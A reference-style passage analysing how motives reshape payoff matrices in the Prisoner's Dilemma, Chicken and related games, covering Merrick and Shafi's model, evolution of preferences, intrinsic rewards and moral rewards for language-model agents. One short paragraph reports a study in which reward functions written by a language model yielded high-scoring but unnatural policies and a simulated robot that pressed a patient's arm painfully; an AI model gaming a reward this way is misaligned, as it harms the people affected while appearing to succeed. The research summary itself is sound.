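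In Leader, suppose the agent with high I\* walks and the other waits. The waiting agent gets 3, which is too much for it, so it would rather walk too and get 1. When both walk, the first agent does better by waiting. Its partner then walks alone and gets 4, so it would prefer to wait. When both wait, the first agent would rather walk, which returns them to where they began. The roles can describe where pairs were during thirty rounds, but neither agent has a reason to stay in them. The hero's role is also a strange one for an agent with high I\*, since the friend who gives way gets only 3, while the friend who insists gets 4.

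### The boundary between the two outcomes

When a perceived game has both (C, C) and (D, D) as equilibria, Merrick and Shafi give a rule for which one a pair of players will reach. The pair ends in mutual cooperation if their starting probabilities of cooperating add up to more than 2M, and in mutual defection if they add up to less.

The rule is exact only when M = 1/2 (this reference's own calculation). In the continuous version of the dynamics, dividing the equation for p by the equation for q and integrating gives the true boundary:

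M ln p + (1 − M) ln(1 − p) = M ln q + (1 − M) ln(1 − q)

with one of p and q above M and the other below it. When M is 1/2, this reduces to p(1 − p) = q(1 − q), which means p + q = 1, in agreement with the rule. For any other M the boundary is a curve. It touches Merrick and Shafi's straight line at the point where both probabilities equal M and bends away from it elsewhere.

For example, two agents with I\* = 3.2 have M = 0.625 and 2M = 1.25. Suppose one starts with a 0.95 probability of cooperating and the other with 0.25. The sum is 1.20, which is below 2M, so the rule predicts mutual defection. But the first agent is nearly certain of its choice and changes slowly, while the second, facing a near-certain cooperator, quickly learns to cooperate. After four rounds their probabilities are about 0.85 and 0.65, both above M, and the pair goes on to mutual cooperation.

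The error is small in practice. At I\* = 3.2, the rule predicts that about 28% of random starting points lead to mutual cooperation, while the exact boundary gives about 32%. In a simulation of 100 pairs, a difference of four pairs would be easy to miss. The theorems about equilibria do not depend on the rule.

### How many dilemmas survive

If players' motives vary, only some of those who are given a Prisoner's Dilemma will perceive one. Merrick and Shafi suppose that I\* is equally likely to be anywhere between S and T. The dilemma survives when I\* is above (T + R)/2, and the share of the scale above that point is:

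(T − R) / (2(T − S))

With evenly spaced payoffs this is 1/6, or about 17%. Merrick and Shafi compare it with a result from biology. In *Individual variation evades the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Johnson, Stopka and Bell (2002) argued that researchers have hardly ever found the dilemma in nature because animals differ in what they stand to gain. They added random errors to the four payoffs of a dilemma. When the payoffs were evenly spaced and the variance of the errors was twice the interval between them, the payoffs kept the order a dilemma requires 15.8% of the time. Merrick and Shafi take the similarity between the two figures as support for their method.

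Both figures are for one player. Merrick and Shafi say that a true dilemma requires both players to have I\* in the high range, but they calculate the share for only one. For two players with independent motives, the share is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 2.8% (this reference's own calculation). Johnson and colleagues square their 15.8% to get 2.5%. The comparison therefore holds if both figures cover the same number of players, but the share of games that remain true dilemmas is much smaller than Merrick and Shafi's text suggests.

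However, the closeness of the numbers only weakly supports the model, because each depends on a free choice. When Johnson and colleagues used half as much variance relative to the interval, 37.6% of the matrices survived, and when they used twice as much, 9.1% did. With enough noise, the order of the payoffs would be random, and 1 matrix in 24 would survive by chance. Merrick and Shafi's 1/6 depends on I\* being evenly spread between 1 and 4, for which they offer no evidence. The two models also change the game differently, since Johnson and colleagues vary each payoff separately and Merrick and Shafi shift all four with one number.

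Mutual defection can remain the outcome even when the players' motives mean they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. On Merrick and Shafi's assumptions, 1/6 of players always defect, 1/6 always cooperate, and the other 2/3 want to match their partner. A matcher who meets a constant defector will defect too. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium for pairs of two defectors (1/36 of all pairs) and pairs of a defector and a matcher (8/36). Together these make up a quarter of all pairs, nine times the share in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

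### The comparison with people

Merrick and Shafi's main evidence from human behaviour is a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Kenneth Terhune. Terhune sorted people by whether achievement, affiliation or power was their strongest motive, and had pairs of the same type play the Prisoner's Dilemma, both once and repeatedly. When both players cooperated in the first round of the repeated game, achievement-motivated pairs cooperated with each other in 46.8% of later rounds, compared with 9.4% for power-motivated pairs.

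The model can produce a difference in this direction. Power-motivated players, with I\* above 3.5, defect no matter how the game begins. Achievement-motivated players, with I\* between 3 and 3.5, have two equilibria, and a cooperative start can lead them to the better one.

However, this qualitative match does not test the model. Nobody measured the participants' I\*, and Merrick and Shafi chose ranges for the two groups that give the right pattern. They list finding the ranges that best represent each motive as an open problem, and note that the groups seem to overlap a good deal. The achievement range alone allows for almost any result. If starting probabilities are random, the model implies that five in six pairs who cooperate in the first round will settle on mutual cooperation at I\* = 3.0, but this share falls towards zero as I\* approaches 3.5. An observed figure of 10% or 80% would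 therefore have fitted the model as well as 46.8% did.

The comparison also leaves out affiliation. The model's boldest prediction about the dilemma is that two players with I\* below 1.5 will always end up cooperating, but Merrick and Shafi give no figure for Terhune's affiliation-motivated pairs. They say this case is less useful for modelling people than for designing agents.

In a longer experiment, reported in *"Wash-In," "Wash-Out," and Systemic Effects in Extended Prisoner's Dilemma*, Terhune (1974) had pairs with matching motives play 150 rounds for money. By the end, the groups differed considerably in how much they cooperated, which supports the general idea that motives matter in this game. But some groups did not behave as Terhune had predicted, and the effect of the first round faded. The fading fits poorly with Merrick and Shafi's account of achievement motivation. In their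 model, players between 1.5 and 3.5 who start on the cooperative side of the boundary stay there, so early differences should last.

A more basic difficulty in inferring a motive from a choice is that different motives can lead to the same choice. In a dissertation on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hartman found at least five motives that could lead a player to defect, including a wish to gain as much as possible, a wish to reduce the other player's payoff, and a wish to avoid risk. A power-motivated pair that keeps defecting could be acting on any of these. An experimenter could separate them by changing the payoffs. Raising only T gives a greedy player more reason to defect, but in Merrick and Shafi's model it raises the threshold, so some players with a fixed I\* start cooperating. Neither of Terhune's results comes from such a comparison.

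### Mistake or preference

The word "perceived" suggests that the player is mistaken. Merrick and Shafi describe I\* as a lens through which players see a game, and Merrick's later paper, *The Role of Implicit Motives in Strategic Decision-Making*, calls the effect misperception. The formula is also consistent with a player who understands the payoffs perfectly and likes some of them more than others, and this reading has different consequences.

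If I\* is a preference, the perceived game is the actual game, because payoffs are usually taken to represent everything a player cares about. Two people with I\* = 3.2 who receive the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma are then playing a Stag Hunt, and a theorist who called it a Prisoner's Dilemma would have written down the wrong numbers. Classical game theory handles such players easily once their preferences are in the matrix, although Merrick and Shafi say it does not capture them.

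On this reading, a change of motive can remove one dilemma and create another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Prisoner's Dilemma does not depend on selfishness, because people who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than they could have together. For example, the players with I\* = 1.2 care nothing for high payoffs, yet they still trap each other in an outcome that both dislike.

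The biological comparison also fits this reading. Johnson and colleagues vary the payoffs themselves, although Merrick and Shafi describe them as varying players' perceptions. In one of their examples, badgers groom parasites off each other at some risk of catching more. Some badgers have no parasites and others have over a hundred. Being groomed is worth less to a badger without parasites, so one that declines to groom has not misjudged the exchange.

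If I\* is a mistake, on the other hand, experience should correct it. A player who believed that a payoff of 4 was worth 3.2 would discover the error on receiving it. In *Preservation of Misperceptions*, Sasaki models players who may revise their view of the game after each round, and looks for the conditions under which a false view survives because nothing contradicts it. The agents in Merrick and Shafi's simulations collect payoffs for thirty rounds and change their strategies, but I\* stays fixed, as a preference would. With people, an experimenter could explain the payoffs again, check that the players had understood them, and see whether their choices changed.

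When players can be mistaken, a model also needs to represent what each believes about the other. Hypergame theory does this by giving each player a separate game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, trace the idea to Bennett's work in the 1970s and describe how Wang, Hipel and Fraser organised it into levels in 1988. At level zero, everyone sees the same game correctly. At level one, players have different games in mind and do not realise it. At level two, at least one player knows that others may see things differently and reasons about the game they have in mind. Players can be wrong about who is taking part and what actions are available, as well as about payoffs.

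Merrick and Shafi's perceived game is simpler than this. It puts each player's own values into a single matrix, and the learning rule needs no beliefs about the other player's motive because each agent responds only to the outcomes of its own actions. Beliefs would matter if the players had to choose by reasoning in a single round. Suppose that Player 1 has I\* = 3.2, Player 2 has I\* = 3.8, and each assumes that the other is like them. Player 1 sees a Stag Hunt and may cooperate, aiming for (C, C). Player 2 sees a Prisoner's Dilemma and defects. If Player 1 does cooperate, it gets 1, and both are surprised because Player 1 expected cooperation and Player 2 expected defection.

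Trencsenyi and colleagues define a level-one hypergame equilibrium as a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own game. Here that is (D, D). But Player 1 cannot know this, because (C, C) is also an equilibrium in Player 1's game, and a better one. If Player 1 learned of Player 2's motive, the hypergame would move up to level two. Player 1 would then see that Player 2 is going to defect, and would defect too.

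A player therefore needs a way to work out the other's motive. Merrick and Shafi suggest that a robot could watch a person in situations like these four games and infer their motives from their choices. In the 4-3-2-1 dilemma, the person's replies to C and D show only whether I\* is above the 3.5 threshold, below the 1.5 threshold or between the two. The middle range includes both people who prefer mutual cooperation and people who prefer mutual defection. The other games narrow this range. Someone who matches their partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma has I\* above 2.5 if they do the opposite of their partner in Battle of the Sexes, and below 2.5 if they match there too.

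## When a motive that departs from payoff earns more payoff

In the 4-3-2-1 Prisoner's Dilemma, two players with I\* = 1.2 cooperate and get 3 each, which is more than the 2 each that two payoff maximisers get by defecting. But when a player with I\* = 1.2 meets a payoff maximiser, that player gets 1 and the maximiser gets 4.

A motive can therefore help a population that shares it while lowering the payoff of each individual who has it. Every extra cooperator raises the average payoff, but defectors always earn more than cooperators, so the low-I\* players still die out under replicator dynamics. Such a motive can last only if the players who have it earn at least as much as those who don't.

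### Merrick's motivated populations

Merrick looked at both learning and selection in *The Role of Implicit Motives in Strategic Decision-Making*. In the learning simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with I\* = 3.9 learned to defect against everyone, and agents with I\* = 1.1 learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents with I\* = 2.6 adapted to their partner, defecting against an exploiter and cooperating with a cooperator. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, these choices give each type the following payoffs once a pair has settled down (this reference's own calculation):

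| Payoff to an agent with | Partner has I\* = 3.9 | Partner has I\* = 2.6 | Partner has I\* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I\* = 3.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| I\* = 2.6 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| I\* = 1.1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In an equal mix of the three types, the agents with I\* = 3.9 earn at least as much as any other type, but their advantage comes entirely from exploiting the agents with I\* = 1.1. If the agents with I\* = 1.1 die out, the exploiters get 2 from every partner. The agents with I\* = 2.6 also get 2 from exploiters, but can get 3 from each other. A motive that responds to the partner's behaviour can therefore compete with exploiters, while unconditional cooperation cannot.

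Merrick also had the learners play the Snowdrift game, in which two drivers find the road blocked and each can dig or leave the digging to the other. The payoffs are ranked in the same order as in Chicken. Agents with I\* = 2.6 dig whatever the other does, and agents with I\* = 3.9 leave the digging to them. According to Merrick, a power-motivated agent will be the one that refuses to dig whenever its partner has a different motive. This agrees with the best replies when the partner has I\* = 2.6, but not when it has I\* = 1.1, because that pair has no stable roles in Chicken.

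To study selection, Merrick used a common-pool resource game, a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which everyone draws on the same resource. Seven types of agent competed. One type, the "correct perceivers", responded to the actual payoffs, and the other six had I\* values from 125 to 375. The scale is larger because a player's payoff grows with the number of other players. A second set of simulations used the Hawk-Dove game, in which a hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight at an average loss. I\* ranged from 350 down to −150 in this game, so some agents preferred a loss to any other outcome.

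*Evolution of intrinsic motives in a multi-player common pool resource game* (Merrick, 2014) introduced the approach with replicator dynamics and mutation. It reported that a population earned a higher average payoff when it included agents with different motives. The 2015 paper reached the same conclusion, and also found that different types did well in different games and that the population stayed diverse. Merrick describes the higher average as an evolutionary benefit of motivation.

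A higher average does not show that the motives benefit the agents that have them, because mutation can keep a type in the population even when it earns less than the others. Suppose that in the 4-3-2-1 dilemma mutation turns defectors into cooperators at a rate of 0.05. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x) + 0.05(1 − x), and the population settles at 5% cooperators (this reference's own calculation). The average payoff is then 2.05, compared with 2 in a population of only defectors, yet each cooperator earns 1.1 and each defector 2.1. Showing an individual benefit in a simulation would require comparing the payoffs of each type, or turning mutation off and seeing which types remain.

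### Useful misperceptions

In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) found conditions in which selection favours a wrong view of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They distinguish objective rationality, choosing well given the real payoffs, from subjective rationality, choosing well given the payoffs one perceives. Each of their 500 simulated agents inherits a perceived game. It learns how often partners cooperate, then chooses the action with the higher perceived value, except for a one-in-ten chance of doing the opposite. The agent never observes the real payoffs, which affect only its chances of leaving offspring, so experience cannot correct a mistaken perception of the game.

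Each agent plays only with its three neighbours in a network. In every cycle a tenth of the agents die, and the neighbours of each empty place compete to fill it with their offspring. An agent's chance of winning is proportional to the real payoff it has just earned. Offspring inherit the parent's perceived game, with an occasional small mutation.

In this version of the dilemma, a cooperator incurs a cost to give its partner a benefit. When the benefit was about 4.3 times the cost, most agents came to perceive games in which cooperation was the only rational choice, and none perceived the Prisoner's Dilemma they were actually playing. When the benefit was about 2.1 times the cost, most agents perceived the dilemma correctly, and cooperation was much rarer. In existing theory for this kind of network, the boundary is a benefit of three times the cost.

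The agents that cooperated perceived several different false games, all of which make cooperation the best choice. Their perceptions could differ because a misperception affects an agent's offspring only through what the agent does.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues point out that an agent in the friendlier setting that suddenly saw the true payoffs could exploit its neighbours and earn more in the short term. The misperception survives because offspring live near their parents, so cooperators tend to have cooperators as neighbours, and a successful defector soon has its own defecting offspring next door. The researchers add that without some structure of this kind, cooperation would not emerge in the dilemma under any reasonable representation of the agents' behaviour.

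### Motives that others can see

Such a motive can also survive in another way, even when players meet at random. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which a player's preferences determine their choices and the real payoffs from those choices determine which preferences spread. Whether the motive survives depends mainly on whether opponents can observe a player's preferences.

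The game of Chicken shows why a motive that departs from payoff can earn more payoff. A driver who goes straight gets 4 if the other driver swerves and 1 if not, while a driver who swerves gets 3 if the other also swerves and 2 if not. Two payoff maximisers who can't tell which of them will give way may play the mixed equilibrium, in which each swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.5.

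Now suppose that one driver is so proud that swerving alone feels worse than crashing. Going straight is then the proud driver's best choice whatever the other does. If the other driver maximises payoff and knows this, they will swerve, because swerving earns them 2 and crashing earns them 1. The proud driver gets 4, because pride commits them to going straight and the other driver knows it.

Merrick and Shafi's model cannot represent this motive. A player prefers 4 to 3 only if I\* is above 3.5, and prefers 1 to 2 only if I\* is below 1.5. No value of I\* satisfies both conditions, so none makes going straight dominant in Chicken.

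If the pride is hidden, the other driver still swerves only half the time. The proud driver gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, the same as everyone else. If hidden pride spreads until more than half of the drivers in a population go straight, those who swerve earn more on average than those who don't.

Visible pride can spread much further, but it makes the population worse off. Let z be the share of proud drivers, and suppose the rest are payoff maximisers who swerve for proud drivers and play the mixed equilibrium with each other. A proud driver earns 4 − 3z on average, and a payoff maximiser earns 2.5 − 0.5z. These are equal at z = 0.6, where everyone earns 2.2 (this reference's own calculation). Proud drivers gained from their pride while it was rare, but its spread lowered the average from 2.5 to 2.2. The low-I\* players in the Prisoner's Dilemma had the opposite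 effect, since their motive raised the average but lowered their own payoffs.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that, when opponents can see a player's motive, departing from payoff is almost always an advantage. In almost every game, and for almost every family of ways to distort the payoffs a player tries to maximise, some degree of distortion raises the player's actual payoff by changing how opponents play. Selection based only on payoff therefore need not produce payoff maximisers.

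Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, asked which outcomes can last if any preference may arise. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in these symmetric games means that it gives the highest average payoff possible when both players use the same strategy. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs. In the 4-3-2-1 Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore, only mutual cooperation can be stable when preferences are observable, and only mutual defection when they are hidden. In Chicken, the efficient outcome is for both drivers to swerve, so the mixture of proud drivers and payoff maximisers would not survive every possible newcomer.

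Cooperation can enter a population of defectors through a player with I\* = 3.2, who prefers to match the other player's choice. If this player can see motives, it defects against payoff maximisers and gets 2, the same as they do. It can also cooperate with others of its own kind and get 3. If motives are hidden, it almost always meets a defector while its kind is rare, so it defects and gains no advantage. Visible motives do not help a player with I\* = 1.2, which cooperates even with an opponent it knows will defect.

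The argument's weak point is its assumption that players can see each other's motives. A driver who looked proud but would swerve for a truly proud opponent would do better than either type, getting 4 against payoff maximisers and 2 instead of 1 against proud drivers. If such impostors became common, looking proud would no longer give other drivers a reason to give way. In 2001 the economist Larry Samuelson argued that a model of evolving preferences should explain whether players can observe each other's preferences, instead of assuming that they can or cannot. Repeated play offers part of an explanation, since Merrick's agents with I\* = 2.6 adapt to their partners' behaviour without seeing their motives directly.

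### When a limited agent needs a different reward

An agent with no opponents has nobody to influence, but it can still earn more by pursuing something other than its true payoff. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, formulated this as the optimal reward problem. It separates the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which evolution, or a designer, judges the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is:

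r\* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of what happens when the agent learns from reward function r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E means the average over possible environments and histories, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average. The obvious choice is to reward the agent for fitness itself. The search includes that option, so the best reward function can never do worse than it, and the question is when it does better.

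In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small maze with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird builds a model of the maze and plans with it, but the model's predictions are based only on the current observation, so the bird cannot use the fact that it has just checked a corridor and found it empty.

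Singh and colleagues searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently. The best they found was:

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

The variable c counts the steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately gives c = 1 and no bonus, while an action last taken ten steps ago earns a bonus of about 0.89, six times the reward for eating.

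| Reward | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty, best weights | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually finds one worm and then gets stuck, because its model predicts food where it found food before and the next worm never appears there. The novelty bonus keeps the bird moving systematically through the corridors, even though its model is still wrong.

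Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, added a comparison with a bird that keeps track of which corridors it has checked. That bird ate 0.115 worms per step, while the limited bird with the novelty bonus ate 0.075. The bonus made up for much of the food lost to the limitation, but a better model of the maze would still have helped more.

Another version of the maze varied the limitation directly. The bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it moved at random and no reward could help it. If it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it behaved optimally when rewarded only for eating. The novelty bonus helped between these extremes, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

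Here the motive makes up for the agent's own limits. An unlimited agent acting alone gains nothing from a reward that departs from fitness, because it can already find the best policy. In the commitment argument, by contrast, the proud driver in Chicken can gain even as a perfect reasoner, because the benefit comes from the other driver's response.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues found that the best reward function led an agent to do something like play. The agent lived for 20,000 steps in a room with two boxes, which contained no food for the first 10,000. The reward function gave −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 in other hungry states. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, though this did not immediately improve its fitness, and had already learned how to reach and open them when the food appeared.

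They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating contributes to fitness directly and opening an empty box contributes indirectly, but the same search produced the reward for both. This explains where an intrinsic motive could come from without contradicting Ryan and Deci's definition, since the agent does not open boxes in order to eat later.

### Learning the reward

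Finding a good reward by trial takes a lot of computation. In the box experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each over many simulated lives. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward during a single life, in small steps that improve performance on the designer's measure. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extends the idea to agents that learn a policy directly, without planning. The agent changes its policy to get more reward, while a second learning process changes the intrinsic part of that reward so that the resulting policy earns more of the outside reward.

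Sorg and colleagues tested whether a reward that compensates for an agent's limitations in one environment is useful in another. They used two mazes that misled the same agent in different ways, one with a dark room and one with a strong wind. In the dark maze, the reward tuned for the windy maze did as well as the one tuned for the dark maze. The reverse transfer reduced performance by only about 3%. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes later work in which rewards learned over many lifetimes also transferred to other kinds of agents. Some learned rewards therefore capture something useful about the task as well as correcting a particular agent's faults.

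Learned rewards can also be combined with selection in a social dilemma. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built agents with separate modules so that selection could act at more than one level, and found that the agents could come to tend towards cooperation. The structure of selection mattered, as in the network of Kaznatcheev and colleagues, because selection on individual payoff alone favours defectors.

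All these methods take the designer's measure as given, and a reward that is optimal for a bad measure can produce bad behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions, trains an agent on each, and revises them based on the results. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers watched the trained agents and judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm hard enough to cause severe pain.

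## Motives that take in other players' outcomes

In Merrick and Shafi's model, a motive changes how a player values its own payoff, regardless of what the other player gets. Social psychologists had already developed another way to transform a payoff matrix, in which players also value each other's payoffs.

### Given and effective matrices

Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed this transformation in 1978 as part of interdependence theory, which Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007) summarise in *Self-Interest and Beyond*. A "given" matrix contains each person's outcomes before they take the other person into account. Each person transforms it into an "effective" matrix, which better predicts what they will do. In an example from *Genuine Giving or Selfish Sacrifice* (2003), Peter's friends invite him to watch football at the pub on his partner Jane's birthday. He prefers the football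 in the given matrix, but in the effective matrix he may prefer to stay with Jane if he wants her to be happy.

Van Lange and colleagues list six orientations that can guide the transformation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, they give a player the following values, with the player's own action first in each pair:

| Orientation | What the player maximises | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D | Best reply to C | Best reply to D |
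|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | D | D |
| Cooperation | Sum of both payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | C | C |
| Altruism | Other's payoff | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | C | C |
| Equality | Minus the gap between payoffs | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | C | D |
| Competition | Own payoff minus other's | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | D | D |
| Aggression | Minus the other's payoff | −3 | −4 | −1 | −2 | D | D |

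A player that cares only about equality wants to make the same choice as the other player. So does a player with I\* = 2.5, even though it considers only its own payoff. The two motives can be told apart in Chicken, where the egalitarian still copies the other driver but the player with I\* = 2.5 always swerves.

Outside the laboratory, the given matrix is hard to observe. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) illustrates such a matrix with ratings of who should clean a shared flat. One partner most wants the other to clean alone (+8) and least wants to clean alone himself (−6). The other partner most wants them both to clean (+5). Borden asked 32 couples how they felt about various activities with and without their partners, and found strong evidence of transformation despite uncertainty about the measurements. But someone's feelings about cleaning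 may already include concern for their partner, which is hard to separate out with a questionnaire.

### A weight on the other player's payoff

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about how outcomes are divided between themselves and someone else. The simplest way to put this into a game is to give the other player's payoff a weight, w:

value = own payoff + w × other player's payoff

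An individualist has w = 0, a prosocial player has a positive w, and a competitive player has a negative one. A player with w = 1 maximises the sum of its own payoff and the other player's, and a player with w = −1 maximises its own payoff minus the other player's.

In the 4-3-2-1 dilemma, if a player gives weight w to the other player's payoff, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 4 + w. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 + 4w and defecting is worth 2 + 2w. In both cases the advantage of cooperating is 2w − 1, because cooperation always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Defection therefore dominates when w is below 1/2, and cooperation dominates when w is above 1/2.

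A single weight w therefore has no range of values where players can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, as I\* does between its two thresholds. Two learners with the same w reach the same outcome from any starting point, unless w is exactly 1/2, which makes them indifferent between the two actions.

A player cooperates with a cooperator when w is above (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector when w is above (P − S)/(T − P). These thresholds are equal only when T − R equals P − S. If T rises from 4 to 5, they become 1 and 1/3. A player with w = 0.6, who used to cooperate with everyone, now defects against cooperators and perceives a game of Chicken. A player with I\* = 3.8, who used to defect against everyone, now cooperates with cooperators, because 3 is closer to 3.8 than 5 is. An experimenter could therefore tell the two motives apart by raising T, or more simply by changing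 only the other player's payoffs, which cannot affect a player with only an I\*.

A weight can also represent the proud driver in Chicken, who always drives straight on and whom no value of I\* can describe. Any w below −1/3 produces this behaviour, because the driver then prefers a crash to the other driver's victory.

Real preferences are probably more complicated than a single weight. Van Lange and colleagues argue that concern for joint outcomes and concern for equality usually operate together. If a player also subtracts 0.2 for each unit of difference between the two payoffs, the thresholds in the 4-3-2-1 dilemma separate to w = 0.2 against a cooperator and w = 0.8 against a defector. Between these thresholds, there are again two equilibria.

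### Affiliation or a taste for low payoffs

In the 4-3-2-1 dilemma, Merrick and Shafi's affiliation-motivated player, which has a low I\*, always cooperates, as an altruist does. The two also rank the outcomes similarly. If each outcome is labelled by the player's own payoff, the altruist ranks them S, R, P, T, and a player with I\* = 1.2 ranks them S, P, R, T.

This resemblance comes from the game, in which one player's worst outcomes tend to be good for the other. In Chicken, a crash is the worst outcome for both players, so an altruist swerves when facing a driver who will not, whereas a player with I\* = 1.2 drives on.

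Merrick and Shafi take their definition of affiliation from psychology, where it means contact that "both parties experience as satisfying, stimulating and enriching". Their formula doesn't include the second party's experience. They explain that players motivated by affiliation are avoiding conflict, which makes sense when others also want the high payoff. In Leader, two players with a low I\* may both keep waiting at the turnstile, each declining the prize for going first. Merrick and Shafi call this procrastination, and it fits their explanation. But the same two players may instead both walk and collide. They prefer this to both waiting, whereas players who wanted to avoid conflict would prefer to wait.

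Evidence from people also favours a motive that includes the other player's outcome. Van Lange and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Batson and Ahmad, in which participants learned that their partner in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma had already defected. The partner had also told some of them about a recent break-up. Among participants whom the experimenters had asked to imagine how the partner felt, 45% cooperated anyway, compared with fewer than 5% of the others. Empathy could have this effect by raising w, whereas I\* could explain it only if hearing about the partner's break-up made participants want less money.

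A low I\* is therefore better described as a preference for low payoffs. It is useful to a designer because the agent needs to know only its own payoff. Merrick and Shafi recommend a low I\* for agents that should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. However, such agents may crash in Chicken, while agents with a w above 1/2 will not.

### Guilt, influence and imagined partners

A learning agent's concern for others is usually an extra reward that the agent computes for itself. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used simple versions of guilt, a penalty for getting more than others, and envy, a penalty for getting less. In the 4-3-2-1 dilemma, exploiting a cooperator puts a player 3 ahead, so a guilt penalty above 1/3 per unit makes mutual cooperation more attractive than exploitation, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt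 for that player. Envy makes being exploited even worse.

Hughes and colleagues applied this to longer games, in which selfish behaviour benefits the agent at first and harms the group later. An agent has trouble connecting the harm to actions it took long before. Guilt penalises the selfish action at once, so the researchers call it an "early warning system". In games that allow punishment, envy can help by giving agents a reason to punish free-riders.

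In 2019 Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing what other agents did. They measured influence counterfactually, by estimating how the others would have acted if the agent had done something else. The reward depends on other players' actions but not on their welfare, so an agent can earn it by helping or harming them. It is closest to power among the three motives in Merrick and Shafi's model.

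In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) instead had each agent imagine playing against itself. Two agents each have 4 coins and choose whether to invest them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and divides the result equally between the agents. When f is between 1 and 2, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When f is above 2, investing is best for each agent whatever the other does. The imagined payoff made up 90% of the agent's reward and the real payoff 10%. Some agents observed f exactly, while others observed it with random error (standard deviation 2). The table shows how often they cooperated, averaged over 20 runs.

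| True f | Better for both | f known | f uncertain | f uncertain, with imagined self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Defecting | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | No difference | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | Cooperating | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 | Cooperating | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Imagined self-play restored much of the cooperation lost under uncertainty, but it also produced cooperation at f = 0.5, where cooperating makes both agents poorer. The errors in f largely explain this. An agent playing against a copy of itself gets 4f coins by investing and 4 by keeping its coins, so it should invest whenever f appears to be above 1. By this reference's own calculation, errors of this size make f appear to be above 1 about 40% of the time when it is really 0.5 and 89% of the time when it is 3.5. The agents' cooperation rates follow the same pattern but are somewhat lower.

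Economists have a similar model of a moral person, *homo moralis*, who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the choices *homo moralis* would make in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, and another version on the choices of a purely selfish player.

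### Moral rewards for a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model with moral rewards instead of examples. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and had it play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the payoff table and the previous round's moves, called the actions "action1" and "action2", and asked for the highest possible score. Reinforcement learning then made the replies that earned more reward more likely. The main rewards were:

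| Reward | Amount for each move |
|---|---|
| Game | The model's own points |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Game and deontological | The model's own points, minus 3 for the same offence |

The utilitarian reward gives the other player's payoff a weight of w = 1. In this dilemma, cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so cooperation dominates once w is above 1/3. The deontological reward depends only on the action, which makes it easier to use when an agent cannot see what others receive.

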